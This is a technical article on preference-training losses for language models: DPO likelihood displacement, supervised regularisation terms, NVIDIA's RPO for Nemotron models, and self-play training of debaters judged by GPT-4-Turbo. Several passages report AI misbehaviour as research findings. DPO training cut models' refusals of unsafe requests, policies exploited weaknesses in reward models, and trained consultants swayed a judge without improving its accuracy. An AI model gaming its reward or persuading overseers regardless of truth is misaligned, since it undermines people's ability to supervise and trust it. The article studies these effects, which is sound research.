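| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes, in other spellings |

The shift in the last row is harmless because the probability went to other ways of writing the same reply. In the other rows, some of it went to replies with a different or opposite meaning. Razin and colleagues attribute this to the vectors that a language model stores for its tokens. DPO moves the model's internal state along the preferred token's vector minus the other token's vector. "No" and "Never" have similar vectors, and the subtraction removes what they share. The remaining direction may have little to do with saying no, and any token whose vector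 points that way, even "Yes", becomes more probable.

For longer answers, the researchers derived a similarity score with the same form as the expression above but the opposite sign. The score is *H_w*·*H_l* − ‖*H_w*‖², where *H_w* and *H_l* are the sums of the network's internal states over all the tokens of the better and worse answers. A high score predicts that the better answer's probability will fall. The researchers sorted UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, by this score and ran DPO on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The better answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the fall.

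In their last experiment, this made two chat models refuse fewer unsafe requests, although the training was meant to make them refuse more. Both models already refused most such requests. For each request, the researchers sampled two answers, marked a refusal as better than a non-refusal, and used a reward model to break ties. For more than 70 per cent of the requests, both answers were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT. Training the models to prefer one refusal over another had shifted probability to answers that complied.

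Soft labels should help with pairs like these if the judge gives the two refusals nearly equal scores, since the target margin is then close to zero. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also links displacement to pairs whose preference signal is weak or ambiguous. But similar texts do not always get similar scores. Two solutions to a sum can differ in one digit, and a judge that checks the result would give one full marks and the other none. The soft label for such a pair is near 1, and the loss pushes the two solutions apart as strongly as DPO does.

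### The combined loss

The usual remedy is to add the loss from supervised fine-tuning, computed on the better answer only:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pref}}(m)\;-\;\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)$$

The first part can be DPO, the soft-label cross-entropy or any other loss on the margin. The second part is the negative log-likelihood of the better answer, weighted by α. Meta used such a term for Llama 3.1 and NVIDIA for Nemotron-4 340B, and it has also been used to train models that debate before a judge.

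In the calculation for a single pair, the term adds α‖*g_w*‖² to the change in the better answer's log-probability. This quantity is never negative, so the term always counteracts the fall. In the three-answer example, it removes the tie between the two policies, because −α log π(*a*) is lowest when the policy always produces *a*.

But *c* would also end up with zero probability if it were an excellent answer missing from the dataset. A smaller α makes the policy approach that minimum more slowly but does not move it. The term is therefore a useful counterweight during a short training run, but optimising it for its own sake is harmful.

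### How small a weight can matter

Weights as small as 0.00001 can still matter beside a DPO loss of 0.693, because the policy is updated by the gradient, and the preference gradient carries a factor of β. Per unit of the better answer's log-probability, DPO's gradient has size βσ(−*m*), which is β/2 at the first step. With β at 0.001, that is 0.0005, and an α of 0.00001 is 2 per cent of it.

This assumes that the supervised loss is summed over the answer's tokens. Many implementations average it instead, which divides the gradient by the answer's length. For an answer of 500 tokens, the same α then gives 0.004 per cent. A value of α is therefore hard to interpret without knowing β and whether the loss is summed or averaged.

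Soft labels make the supervised term larger relative to the preference gradient, because that gradient starts out smaller. With η at 0.25, the initial force (the soft label minus one half) is 0.122 for pair A and 0.405 for pair B, compared with 0.5 under DPO. A summed term with the same α and β is about 8 per cent of the preference gradient for pair A and 2.5 per cent for pair B. Relative to the preference gradient, the policy therefore imitates the winner of a close pair more than the winner of a clear one, which is the opposite of what one would want.

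Even at 2 per cent, the supervised term can prevent the fall on a single pair only when *g_w*·*g_l* exceeds ‖*g_w*‖² by less than 2 per cent. In the example with gradients of 1 and 1.5, the term would need to be half as large as the preference gradient. Where a tiny weight works, it is probably because its effects accumulate. The supervised gradients of thousands of good answers all raise the probability of good answers in general, while the preference gradients point in many directions and partly cancel.

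### Evidence from reasoning problems

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) support the term with experiments in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. They started with Llama-2-70B-Chat and about 7,500 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K. The model wrote 30 solutions to each problem, and a program checked the final answers. They paired correct solutions with incorrect ones and trained the model on these pairs using DPO plus an SFT term averaged over tokens, with β at 0.1 and α at 1. They then repeated the process with the new model. Accuracy rose from 55.6 per cent to 73.1 per cent after one round and 81.6 per cent after four.

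A comparison run used plain DPO on the first round's pairs to isolate the effect of the supervised term. The same comparison was made on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and MATH, a set of competition maths problems.

| Accuracy after one round (%) | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
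| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with the SFT term | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

DPO with the supervised term beat both DPO alone and supervised fine-tuning alone on all three tasks, although on MATH it was less than a point ahead of supervised fine-tuning. Doing the supervised training first and DPO afterwards did not give the same benefit. On GSM8K, Pang and colleagues found that DPO alone lowered the log-probability of the correct solutions, while DPO with the term raised it. The margin between correct and incorrect solutions grew in both cases. Supervised training alone raised the probability of the incorrect solutions almost as much as that of the correct ones.

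*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) objects that with β at 0.1 and α at 1, the supervised gradient on the better answer is at least ten times the preference gradient. This is true when the supervised term is summed over tokens, but Pang and colleagues averaged theirs. For a 200-token solution, their supervised gradient is 0.005 per unit of log-probability, while DPO's starts at 0.05. The supervised gradient becomes the larger of the two only when the margin passes about 2.9. The objection does hold late in training, when DPO's weight has shrunk and α has stayed the same.

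This setting favours the supervised term. Every better answer had a correct result, so there was little harm in imitating it. The paired solutions came from the model itself and dealt with the same problem, so their gradients probably overlapped. Pang and colleagues say it is unclear whether the term is necessary when the answers come from other models.

### The term as protection against unseen answers

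Liu and colleagues derive the same loss from theory. A preference dataset covers only some of the possible answers, so many reward functions fit the recorded preferences equally well. Some of these functions give a high reward to an answer like *c* that nobody compared with another answer. A policy trained with such a function would learn to write *c*.

Their remedy is to choose the policy that does best against the least favourable plausible reward function. For any policy, an imagined adversary picks a reward function that fits the data reasonably well but gives the policy's answers as little reward as possible, relative to the answers of some baseline. With κ as the weight on this second aim, the problem is

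$$\max_\pi\min_r\Big\{\kappa\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y_\pi)-r(x,y_{\mathrm{base}})\big]-\kappa\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{data}}(r)\Big\}$$

Here *y*_π is an answer from the policy, *y*_base is an answer from the baseline, and the last term is the Bradley–Terry loss of the reward function on the dataset. Under some regularity conditions, the maximum and the minimum can change places. The inner problem is then to find the best policy for a fixed reward function, which is the RLHF objective, and its exact solution is the reweighted reference policy from which DPO starts. Its value is β log *Z*(*x*). Substituting the implicit reward for *r* cancels log *Z*(*x*), and what remains, apart from a constant, is

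$$-\kappa\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_{\mathrm{base}}|x)+\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}$$

If the baseline answers are the better answers in the dataset, this is DPO with an SFT term of weight κβ. Liu and colleagues prove that if the dataset covers a policy well, the resulting policy's shortfall against it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs. The guarantee applies to the exact solution, which a large network trained for an epoch or two may not find.

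Their experiments show smaller gains than the reasoning results do. They set κ to 0.005, which makes the summed term 1 per cent of DPO's initial gradient whatever β is. On 150 held-out prompts for each of two models with about 7 billion parameters, GPT-4 preferred the version with the term to plain DPO 56 and 54 per cent of the time. The standard error is about 4 points, so either result could be due to chance. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where the same version of GPT-4 writes the baseline answers and picks the winner, the length-corrected win rate rose from 21.2 to 23.3 per cent for one model and from 15.4 to 15.5 for the other. The term did keep the log-probability of the better answers clearly higher than plain DPO did.

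### Several methods called RPO

Three methods share the abbreviation RPO. Liu and colleagues use it for regularized preference optimization. Pang and colleagues call their method Iterative RPO, where the R stands for reasoning, and *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) uses that name for the combined loss. NVIDIA's RPO is reward-aware preference optimisation, which fits the model margin to the judge's score gap, while the other two losses contain no scores. NVIDIA also added an SFT term for Nemotron-4 340B, so the presence of an SFT term in a paper or training script doesn't show which method is meant, and readers have to check the formula for a score gap. We use RPO only for NVIDIA's method.

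### Imitating mediocre answers

A preference loss compares two answers, so the policy can learn something useful from a pair even when both are bad. The SFT term trains the policy to produce the preferred answer, whether or not that answer is good. If a judge scores two answers 4 and 1, the preference loss trains the policy to favour the first over the second, while the SFT term trains it to write answers like the first. In the refusal experiment, both answers in some pairs complied with an unsafe request, and on those pairs the SFT term would have made a harmful answer more likely.

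A pipeline that keeps its scores can avoid most of this. It could use LLM-jp-4's rule that the best answer must score above 6, although that team trained with plain DPO. Alternatively, a developer can keep the pair scored 4 and 1 in the preference loss but set α to zero for it, so that the policy imitates only answers above a threshold. A threshold does not help when the judge gives a bad answer a high score. The theory of Liu and colleagues also allows a different baseline, such as answers sampled from the starting model, which would keep the policy close to its old behaviour rather than pull it towards the dataset.

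Filtering the training pairs can also address the fall. Razin and colleagues found that adding an SFT term prevented the drop in refusals, but plain DPO on the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores produced a higher refusal rate.

### Later tests

The case for a higher likelihood is weaker in open-ended conversation than in maths. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained two sizes of Cohere's Command R model with DPO and two other losses at a range of settings. They used a reward model to compare the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with GPT-3.5-Turbo's. Policies that gave the better answers a higher likelihood did not reliably win more often, and a curve fitted the relationship about a quarter better than a straight line. High likelihood was associated with better recall of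 facts, and slightly lower likelihood with more varied output and better performance on new prompts. Some displacement may therefore be a normal part of learning to write answers that are not in the preference data. Shi and colleagues suggest monitoring the policy's ten most probable next tokens instead. They take the fall in likelihood to have gone too far if the total probability of those tokens shrinks or starts to concentrate on fewer of them.

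Recent tests mostly favour the term, but only at the right weight. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* reports that the combined loss outperformed DPO in its setting. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tried weights from 0.01 to 0.5 and got the best AlpacaEval 2.0 result at 0.03. At 0.5, the two losses were about equal at the start of training, so the best weight was less than a tenth of the one that balanced them. Cho and colleagues plotted the loss for a single pair and found that weights of 0.01 and 0.1 left DPO's problem in place, while a weight of 10 moved the policy far from the reference. These weights do not transfer from one setup to another.

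In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026), DPO lowered Mistral-7B-Instruct's average over seven benchmarks of knowledge and common sense by 2.8 points, while DPO with an SFT term scored 3.9 points above one of the paper's starting models. Such benchmarks reward recall, so this agrees with Shi and colleagues' finding about facts. In video generation, *Reg-DPO* (2025) found that plain DPO ended in grid-like blurring and that adding the SFT term made training more stable. By default, the term's weight adapts during training, because too strong a term could hinder preference learning.

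DPO-Positive (2024) adds a penalty only when the better answer's probability falls below its value under the reference policy, so it doesn't keep pushing the policy to imitate an answer that is already likely enough. Cho and colleagues point out that its loss can still reach its minimum when the worse answer has zero probability and the better one has a probability well below one. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) instead adjusts how strongly training pushes down the worse answer, based on the current probabilities of both answers. This targets the side effect that lowers the better answer's probability.

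## Nemotron-4 340B: the method in a large model

In June 2024 NVIDIA released Nemotron-4 340B, a family of openly available models with 340 billion parameters. It consists of a base model, a chat model and a reward model. In the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), NVIDIA introduced RPO, which it used to train the chat model after supervised fine-tuning and a stage of DPO.

The team had noticed that some rejected answers in its preference data were only slightly worse than the chosen ones, while others were much worse. In both cases, DPO tries to widen the gap in likelihood between the two answers. According to NVIDIA, this leads to overfitting and to "unlearning", in which the model becomes less likely to write a good answer because it was paired with a slightly better one.

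RPO instead fits the model margin to the score gap, and NVIDIA used the KL version of its loss. Suppose η is 1 and the reward model scores two answers 0.2 apart. The soft label is then 0.55, and the loss stops increasing the margin once it reaches 0.2. At that point, the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the margin would still have a magnitude of 0.45.

This only partly fixes the problem NVIDIA described, because the loss depends on the gap between the two answers' scores, not on how good the answers are. A pair of excellent answers and a pair of poor ones get the same target if their gaps are equal. A good answer paired with a much better one still becomes much less likely relative to it.

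### Building the pairs

NVIDIA generated over 98 per cent of the alignment data with language models. People annotated only about 20,000 examples. Half were for supervised fine-tuning, and the other half formed HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated answers that NVIDIA used for reward modelling and preference training.

NVIDIA had several intermediate models answer each prompt so that the pairs would contain varied answers. It also built harder pairs from multiple answers by its best model at the time. The first data generator was Mistral AI's open model Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. NVIDIA used its output to train an early version of the 340B chat model, which then generated better data for the next version.

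For some prompts, such as maths problems and instructions like "answer in three paragraphs", answers could be checked with a program or a known solution. The correct answer became the chosen one and an incorrect answer the rejected one.

Other prompts needed a judge. At first, the team had a language model compare two answers in both orders, and kept the pair only if the verdict stayed the same. It later switched to its own reward model because that model did better on RewardBench, a collection of pairs in which the better answer is already known. In the Chat-Hard category, where the answers are difficult to tell apart, the reward model was right 87 per cent of the time and the prompted judge 54 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Other prompted language models did better there, including two versions of GPT-4 that scored about 75 per cent, so the result doesn't rule out prompted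 judges in general.

The switch also gave NVIDIA the scores that RPO needs, because the reward model rates each answer separately, whereas a comparison only picks a winner. To build the reward model, the team replaced the final layer of the base model with one that predicts five ratings: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The reward is a weighted sum of these ratings. NVIDIA found that reward models trained to predict ratings captured small differences between similar answers better than models trained only to rank pairs.

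NVIDIA didn't train Nemotron-4 340B's reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss, so its score gaps don't estimate log-odds, and there is no particular reason to start with η at 1. The RewardBench result doesn't help in choosing η, because it measures only how often the reward model puts two answers in the right order.

For pairs checked by a program, the reward model might still score a well-written but wrong solution above a correct one. NVIDIA's formula takes both rewards from that model, so the target margin would then favour the wrong solution. NVIDIA's *Model Alignment by DPO, RPO, and IPO*, a guide to its public training software, describes an alternative for datasets without scores, in which every chosen answer gets one default reward and every rejected answer gets another. All the pairs then have the same target margin, as in conservative DPO. The technical report doesn't specify which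 approach NVIDIA took for the maths pairs in Nemotron-4.

### One stage of DPO and three rounds of RPO

NVIDIA had trouble with plain DPO before it tried RPO. The probabilities of both answers fell during training, even when the chosen answer was good. With long enough training the policy overfitted, and a gain on one benchmark usually came with a loss on another. NVIDIA added an SFT term because of these problems and because other models had written many of the answers. It also used the reward model to select pairs with good chosen answers when no program could check the answers.

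This left 160,000 pairs, on which the team trained for one epoch in batches of 256. It tuned β between 0.0003 and 0.003, and the SFT weight between 0.00001 and 0.001. If the SFT loss is summed over tokens, the SFT gradient with respect to the chosen answer's log-probability ranges from less than 1 per cent of DPO's initial gradient to nearly seven times that gradient.

Such small values of β may help to explain the overfitting. With β at 0.001, a difference of 100 between the two log-ratios gives a margin of only 0.1. The force falls only from 0.5 to 0.475, so DPO would keep widening the difference almost as strongly as at the start.

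The RPO stage began from the DPO checkpoint, which also served as the reference policy. NVIDIA used 300,000 pairs with less strict filtering of the chosen answers and an SFT weight of 0.00001. It fixed η at 1 and the learning rate at 3 × 10⁻⁷, and searched for β between 0.001 and 1. Only the ratio η/β affects the final policy, so the search over β could make up for the reward model's arbitrary units.

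NVIDIA ran three rounds of RPO. Each started from the checkpoint produced by the previous round and used that checkpoint as its new reference policy. This changes what the finite target means. Write π₀ for the DPO checkpoint and π₃ for the policy after three rounds. If every round fits a pair exactly, with the same β and the same scores *s*₁ and *s*₂, then

$$\frac{\pi_3(y_1|x)}{\pi_3(y_2|x)}=\frac{\pi_0(y_1|x)}{\pi_0(y_2|x)}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{3\eta}{\beta}(s_1-s_2)\Big)$$

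With η and β both at 1, a reward gap of 2 multiplies the odds between two answers by 7.4 in one round and by 403 in three. A single round with β at one third would have the same target as three rounds with β at 1. The number of rounds therefore also sets the strength of training, and enough rounds would make even two answers with nearly equal rewards differ greatly in probability.

### The scores after each stage

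NVIDIA tested the checkpoint from each stage. MT-Bench uses GPT-4-Turbo to grade conversations out of 10, and IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify. In the IFEval row, a prompt counts as a success only if the model follows every instruction in it. MMLU tests knowledge, GSM8K tests maths, and HumanEval tests programming.

| | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | RPO, round 1 | RPO, round 2 | RPO, round 3 |
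|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 7.99 | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
| IFEval (%) | 61.4 | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |
| GSM8K (%) | 87.9 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| HumanEval (%) | 66.5 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| MMLU (%) | 78.3 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 78.7 |

These scores were competitive among open models in mid-2024 but are now of historical interest. By December 2025, an NVIDIA base model with about 3 billion active parameters had scored 92.3 per cent on GSM8K before any post-training, although its prompts included eight worked examples (*Nemotron 3 Nano*, 2025). The MT-Bench figures are not comparable with most published ones because NVIDIA corrected mistakes in 13 of the 30 reference answers for reasoning, maths and coding, which lowered scores by about 0.8 on average.

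As NVIDIA concluded, RPO improved every metric between the DPO checkpoint and the final model, but not in every round. HumanEval fell in the second round and MT-Bench in the third. HumanEval has only 164 problems, which gives each score a standard error of about 3.5 points, so its rises and falls could be due to chance. MMLU hardly changed, which is mildly encouraging because the team had seen long DPO training lower it.

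The rise in IFEval is much too large to be noise. Of the 18.2 points gained after DPO, 16.5 came in the first round of RPO. But the RPO stage changed more than the loss. It had nearly twice as many pairs, looser filtering, a fresh reference policy and a different range of β, and it started from a model that had already been through DPO.

IFEval is also the benchmark where the choice of data is most likely to matter. NVIDIA created its instruction-following prompts using templates from the paper that introduced IFEval, and used a program to check which answers followed the instructions. The preference data also included problems from GSM8K's training set. A large number of such pairs could raise the IFEval and GSM8K scores under many preference losses, including DPO.

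On the other hand, the DPO stage had raised IFEval by only 0.3 points. If its 160,000 pairs already contained plenty of these instructions, some other feature of the RPO stage made them much more effective. The looser filter alone would not have added more of them, because NVIDIA filtered only the pairs that a program could not check. But NVIDIA gave no breakdown of either dataset, so the table isn't enough to determine the cause.

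The Nemotron-4 results show that RPO can train a very large model for several rounds without an obvious loss of knowledge, but they don't show that RPO is better than DPO. Isolating the effect of the loss would require a DPO run on the same 300,000 pairs, from the same checkpoint and for the same number of rounds, with β tuned just as carefully, and NVIDIA reported no such run. Sun and colleagues published a controlled comparison the following year.

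### RPO in the Llama-Nemotron models

NVIDIA used RPO again for two of the three reasoning models in *Llama-Nemotron* (2025). These models start from Meta's Llama 3 family and can either reason at length before answering or reply directly. This time NVIDIA sampled the training answers from the model being trained. It trained the 8-billion-parameter Nano offline, and for the 49-billion-parameter Super it sampled and scored new answers during training.

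| | Nemotron-4 340B | Llama-Nemotron Nano | Llama-Nemotron Super |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds of RPO | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| η | 1 | Not given | 3 |
| β | Searched from 0.001 to 1 | 0.03 | 0.00001 |
| Learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Main reported gain | IFEval, 61.7 to 79.9 | IFEval, 69.9 to 79.3 with reasoning and 82.1 without | Arena Hard, 69.1 to 88.1 |

Arena Hard uses a language model to judge answers to difficult chat prompts. Super's large gain came after two rounds of 500 training steps, with prompts from HelpSteer2 and scores from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. NVIDIA also reported improvements on every other benchmark it used except IFEval. Neither the prompts nor the reward model targeted maths, science or coding, so the team suggested that the training had helped Super make better use of skills it already had.

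IFEval scores rose sharply in two of the three cases but not for Super. The training data seems to explain this difference better than the loss does. Nemotron-4's preference data included instructions that a program could check, and Nano's second round of RPO specifically targeted instruction following. Super's RPO training used general prompts and a judge of general helpfulness. NVIDIA had already trained Super on instruction following with a different algorithm, and found that improving either conversation or instruction following tended to make the other worse. To balance the two, it merged several versions of the model.

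For Nano, RPO was the only training between the supervised model and the released one, so comparing the two shows its effect more clearly. With reasoning turned on, accuracy rose from 94.4 to 95.4 per cent on 500 maths problems, but fell from 51.6 to 47.1 per cent on a competition paper with only 15 questions. NVIDIA reported no DPO run to compare with either Nano or Super.

It is also unclear what effect the RPO loss had with Super's settings. If η and β enter the loss as they did for Nemotron-4, a score gap of 1 gives a target margin of 3, so the two log-ratios would have to differ by 3/0.00001, or 300,000. For answers of 1,000 tokens, that is an average of 300 per token, and no realistic amount of training could produce that. Even a difference of 1,000 would give a margin of only 0.01.

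In that case σ(*m*) stayed very close to one half, so the force on each pair was almost exactly the soft label minus one half. That force is 0.07 for a gap of 0.1, 0.45 for a gap of 1 and nearly 0.5 for a gap of 3. DPO with the same β would have applied a force of about 0.5 to every pair. RPO therefore acted as DPO with less weight on close pairs. GDPO, which scales the margin inside the DPO loss, would have had almost the same effect, since its force at a margin of zero is also the soft label minus one half.

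This would still have protected good answers that narrowly lost, because the loss barely pushed their probability down. But the finite target cannot have prevented overfitting in Super, because the policy never came near that target. The low learning rate, the limit of 500 steps and the fresh answers must have prevented it instead.

The target may have mattered in Nano. If η was 1, a score gap of 1 would have required the log-ratios to differ by about 33, which is quite possible for a long answer. For Nemotron-4, NVIDIA's search covered required differences from 1 to 1,000, so the target could have had a large effect or almost none.

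For Ultra, the largest Llama-Nemotron model with 253 billion parameters, NVIDIA replaced RPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). This reinforcement-learning algorithm samples a group of answers to each prompt, scores them and makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. NVIDIA sampled eight answers per prompt and trained for 30 steps. It had already used GRPO to train Ultra's scientific reasoning, so it may have chosen the algorithm partly for convenience. Super and Ultra differed in too many ways for their results to provide a fair comparison of RPO and GRPO.

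### NVIDIA's move to other reinforcement learning

NVIDIA described *Nemotron 3 Nano* as its first effort to scale up reinforcement learning in post-training. Most of this training used verifiable rewards, which come from checking the result of a task, for example by running code against tests. NVIDIA trained the model on many kinds of task at once and added an RLHF stage. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA added a separate software engineering stage between the verifiable tasks and RLHF. Neither model's training outline lists RPO as a stage.

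NVIDIA kept an offline preference stage for *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), a model that also handles images and video. The stage combined DPO with a second loss that trains the policy to distinguish good answers from bad ones. The labels recorded only whether each answer was correct, so there were no graded scores to fit.

By June 2026, NVIDIA was using a form of GRPO for the main reinforcement-learning stage of *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). It then trained more than ten specialised "teacher" models and combined their skills in one student. The student wrote answers, and the relevant teacher guided its training through the probability it assigned to each token. NVIDIA trained the conversation teacher through several rounds of RLHF, with rewards from a language model that reasons about two answers before scoring them. It built this reward model from Ultra itself because it had found that larger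 policies were increasingly good at exploiting weaknesses in smaller reward models.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) describes much the same approach for Super, the larger of its two models. NVIDIA combined RLHF with verifiable rewards, using GRPO with 16 answers per prompt. It scored the teacher for conversation by comparing its answers with a fixed answer from Google's Gemma 4 and averaging over several criteria. Lightning, the smaller model, had only supervised fine-tuning and training on verifiable rewards.

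NVIDIA therefore still used graded scores, but as rewards in reinforcement learning and no longer as targets for the model margin. None of these reports compares RPO with GRPO on the same model and data, but the change makes sense for other reasons. Once a developer can sample and score many answers during training, there is less need to reduce them to pairs. And when a test can only pass or fail, every pair of a right and a wrong answer has the same score gap, so there are no differences in gap size for RPO to use.

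*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* uses the same conversion from score gaps to probabilities, but to choose between finished attempts at a task. Several copies of Super attempt the same task, and the model then compares the attempts in pairs, giving each a score between 0 and 1. NVIDIA applies the logistic function to each score gap and selects the attempt with the highest average probability of winning. Because the gap cannot exceed 1, no single comparison can give a probability above 0.731, but the size of the gap still affects the ranking. With five attempts per task, this method raised Super's accuracy on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work in a computer terminal, from 62.7 to 71.9 per cent without further training.

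## Training debaters on a judge's confidence

While NVIDIA was developing RPO, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) at New York University arrived at almost the same loss for training language models to debate. Their paper, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, also compares graded scores with plain DPO, a comparison NVIDIA did not make for Nemotron-4 340B.

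### Debate as a way to supervise a model

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two copies of a model defend different answers to a question, and a judge, who can be a person or a weaker model, decides which is right. A judge who could not find the flaw in a wrong answer unaided may still recognise it once the other debater points it out.

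Arnesen and colleagues gave the debaters an advantage by hiding a text from the judge. They took their questions from the harder part of QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about short stories. One debater defended the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. Both could read the story, but the judge saw only the question, the speeches and the passages the debaters quoted, with genuine quotations marked.

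Each debate had two turns. The debaters first wrote opening speeches without seeing each other's. Each then read both openings and wrote a second speech. The judge read all four speeches and gave each answer a probability of being correct.

### Confidence as a score

A debater's score can be the probability the judge assigns to the answer that debater has to defend. This score has the same scale in every debate and can be computed without knowing the right answer. Arnesen and colleagues used the known answers only for testing. They counted the judge as correct if it assigned the right answer a probability above one half.

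A record of wins and losses would discard much of this information. If two speeches lead to confidences of 0.9 and 0.7, both win, so the record contains no preference between them. If two others lead to 0.55 and 0.45, one wins and one loses, although the difference is half as large. Plain DPO could use both pairs by marking the speech with the higher confidence as better, but it would treat the two preferences as equally strong.

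The size of the difference is useful only if the judge's probabilities are reasonably accurate. Before fine-tuning, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident when asked for a percentage. It also agreed with a single advocate 72 per cent of the time, even though the advocate was right only half the time. The researchers therefore fine-tuned it on 1,611 transcripts of debates and one-sided arguments, using the verdicts and confidence levels of human judges. Even then, the percentages it wrote were less well calibrated than the probabilities it assigned to the tokens for the debaters' names, so the researchers used the token probabilities.

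### Scoring one speech in a longer exchange

The judge gives its verdict only at the end of a debate, but DPO compares individual speeches. The two speeches in a pair must also have the same prompt, because otherwise the unknown term β log *Z*(*x*) doesn't cancel. Second speeches from two separate debates usually have different prompts, since they respond to different openings.

Arnesen and colleagues solved both problems by branching each debate:

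1. They chose one debater as the target. It wrote two alternative openings, and its opponent wrote one.
2. Each of the target's openings began its own version of the debate. In each version, the opponent wrote one second speech and the target wrote two alternatives.
3. The judge read the four complete debates that resulted.
4. Each of the target's second speeches received the judge's confidence from the one debate that contained it. Each opening received the average from the two debates that contained it.

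This produces three pairs, one of openings and two of second speeches. Suppose the judge's confidence in the target's answer is 0.9 and 0.7 in the two debates after opening A, and 0.55 and 0.45 in the two after opening B. The table uses the researchers' settings, which multiply each gap by 7 and set β to 0.5.

| Pair | Scores | Gap | Soft label | Target change in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openings A and B | 0.80 and 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.891 | 67 times |
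| Second speeches after A | 0.90 and 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.802 | 16 times |
| Second speeches after B | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.668 | 4 times |

The two speeches in a second-turn pair have the same preceding speeches and the same final speech from the opponent. The gap between their scores therefore comes from the speeches themselves, apart from any inconsistency in the judge. The openings' scores are noisier. If the opponent happens to write a weak second speech after opening A, this raises the scores of both debates that contain A, and therefore A's own score. Sampling more continuations would reduce this noise, but the judge would have to read more debates.

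### The loss

The loss in the paper is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO+}}=H\big(P(y_0\succ y_1),\,P_\theta(y_0\succ y_1)\big)+\alpha\,\pi_\theta(y_w)$$

$$P(y_0\succ y_1)=\sigma\big(\gamma r(y_0)-\gamma r(y_1)\big),\qquad P_\theta(y_0\succ y_1)=\sigma(m)$$

Here *H* is the cross-entropy, *r* is the speech's score, *m* is the model margin for *y*₀ over *y*₁, and *y_w* is the higher-scoring speech. The constant γ has the same role as η, so the first part is the soft-label loss from the Bradley–Terry conversion. Arnesen and colleagues note that this loss is equivalent to the one NVIDIA used in practice.

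After a brief search, they set γ to 7 for debate. Confidence runs from 0 to 1, so the largest possible gap is 1, which gives a target margin of 7 and a soft label of 0.999. Most gaps between two speeches by the same model for the same answer are probably far smaller, so their soft labels stay well below 1.

The last term is the SFT term, with α at 0.005. The researchers say they added it to raise the probability of the better speech, but its printed form cannot be right. Training minimises the loss, so adding α times that probability would push the probability down. The printed term would also have almost no effect, because a 150-token speech has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁵ if the model gives each token a probability of one half. The usual term, −α log π_θ(*y_w*), matches the stated purpose. If the loss is summed over tokens, this term's gradient would start at about 3 per cent of the preference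 gradient for a gap of 0.2 and 6 per cent for a gap of 0.1.

Arnesen and colleagues chose DPO over PPO because it was easier to implement and tune.

### Models and data

The debaters were copies of a long-context version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, since the stories run to more than 10,000 tokens. The team first fine-tuned the model on 2,574 speeches by people and by GPT-4-Turbo, mixed with 1,716 general instructions to preserve its ability to follow instructions.

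Two rounds of preference training followed. Each used 1,252 questions, with the target defending each answer in turn. At three pairs per branched debate, this gave 7,512 pairs, and the judge had to read 10,016 complete debates. For the second round, the first-round model generated new debates, and the team trained on the pairs from both rounds together.

They started the second round from the supervised model again, not from the first round's checkpoint. If the supervised model was also the reference policy, as is usual, the second round did not add a new target on top of the old one, unlike NVIDIA's rounds for Nemotron-4.

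### Better debaters and a more accurate judge

The team tested checkpoints from the second round on 433 questions. The supervised model won 31 per cent of debates against an average checkpoint, and the fully trained model won 67 per cent. When the two debated each other, the fully trained model won 82.5 per cent.

The judge was also 4 percentage points more accurate when it read debates between copies of the trained model than between copies of the supervised one. The judge had never trained on these debaters' speeches, and the debaters were not rewarded for making it more accurate. Arnesen and colleagues give a p-value below 10⁻⁶. One debate on each of 433 questions could hardly produce such a small value, so the test probably pools many debates about the same questions. The gain on these questions is therefore almost certain, but there is weaker evidence that it would hold for other stories.

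For comparison, the team trained models for "consultancy", in which a model with no opponent argues for an assigned answer that is correct half the time. Training increased how often the judge sided with the consultant, from 36 to about 50 per cent of the time, but it did not make the judge any better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

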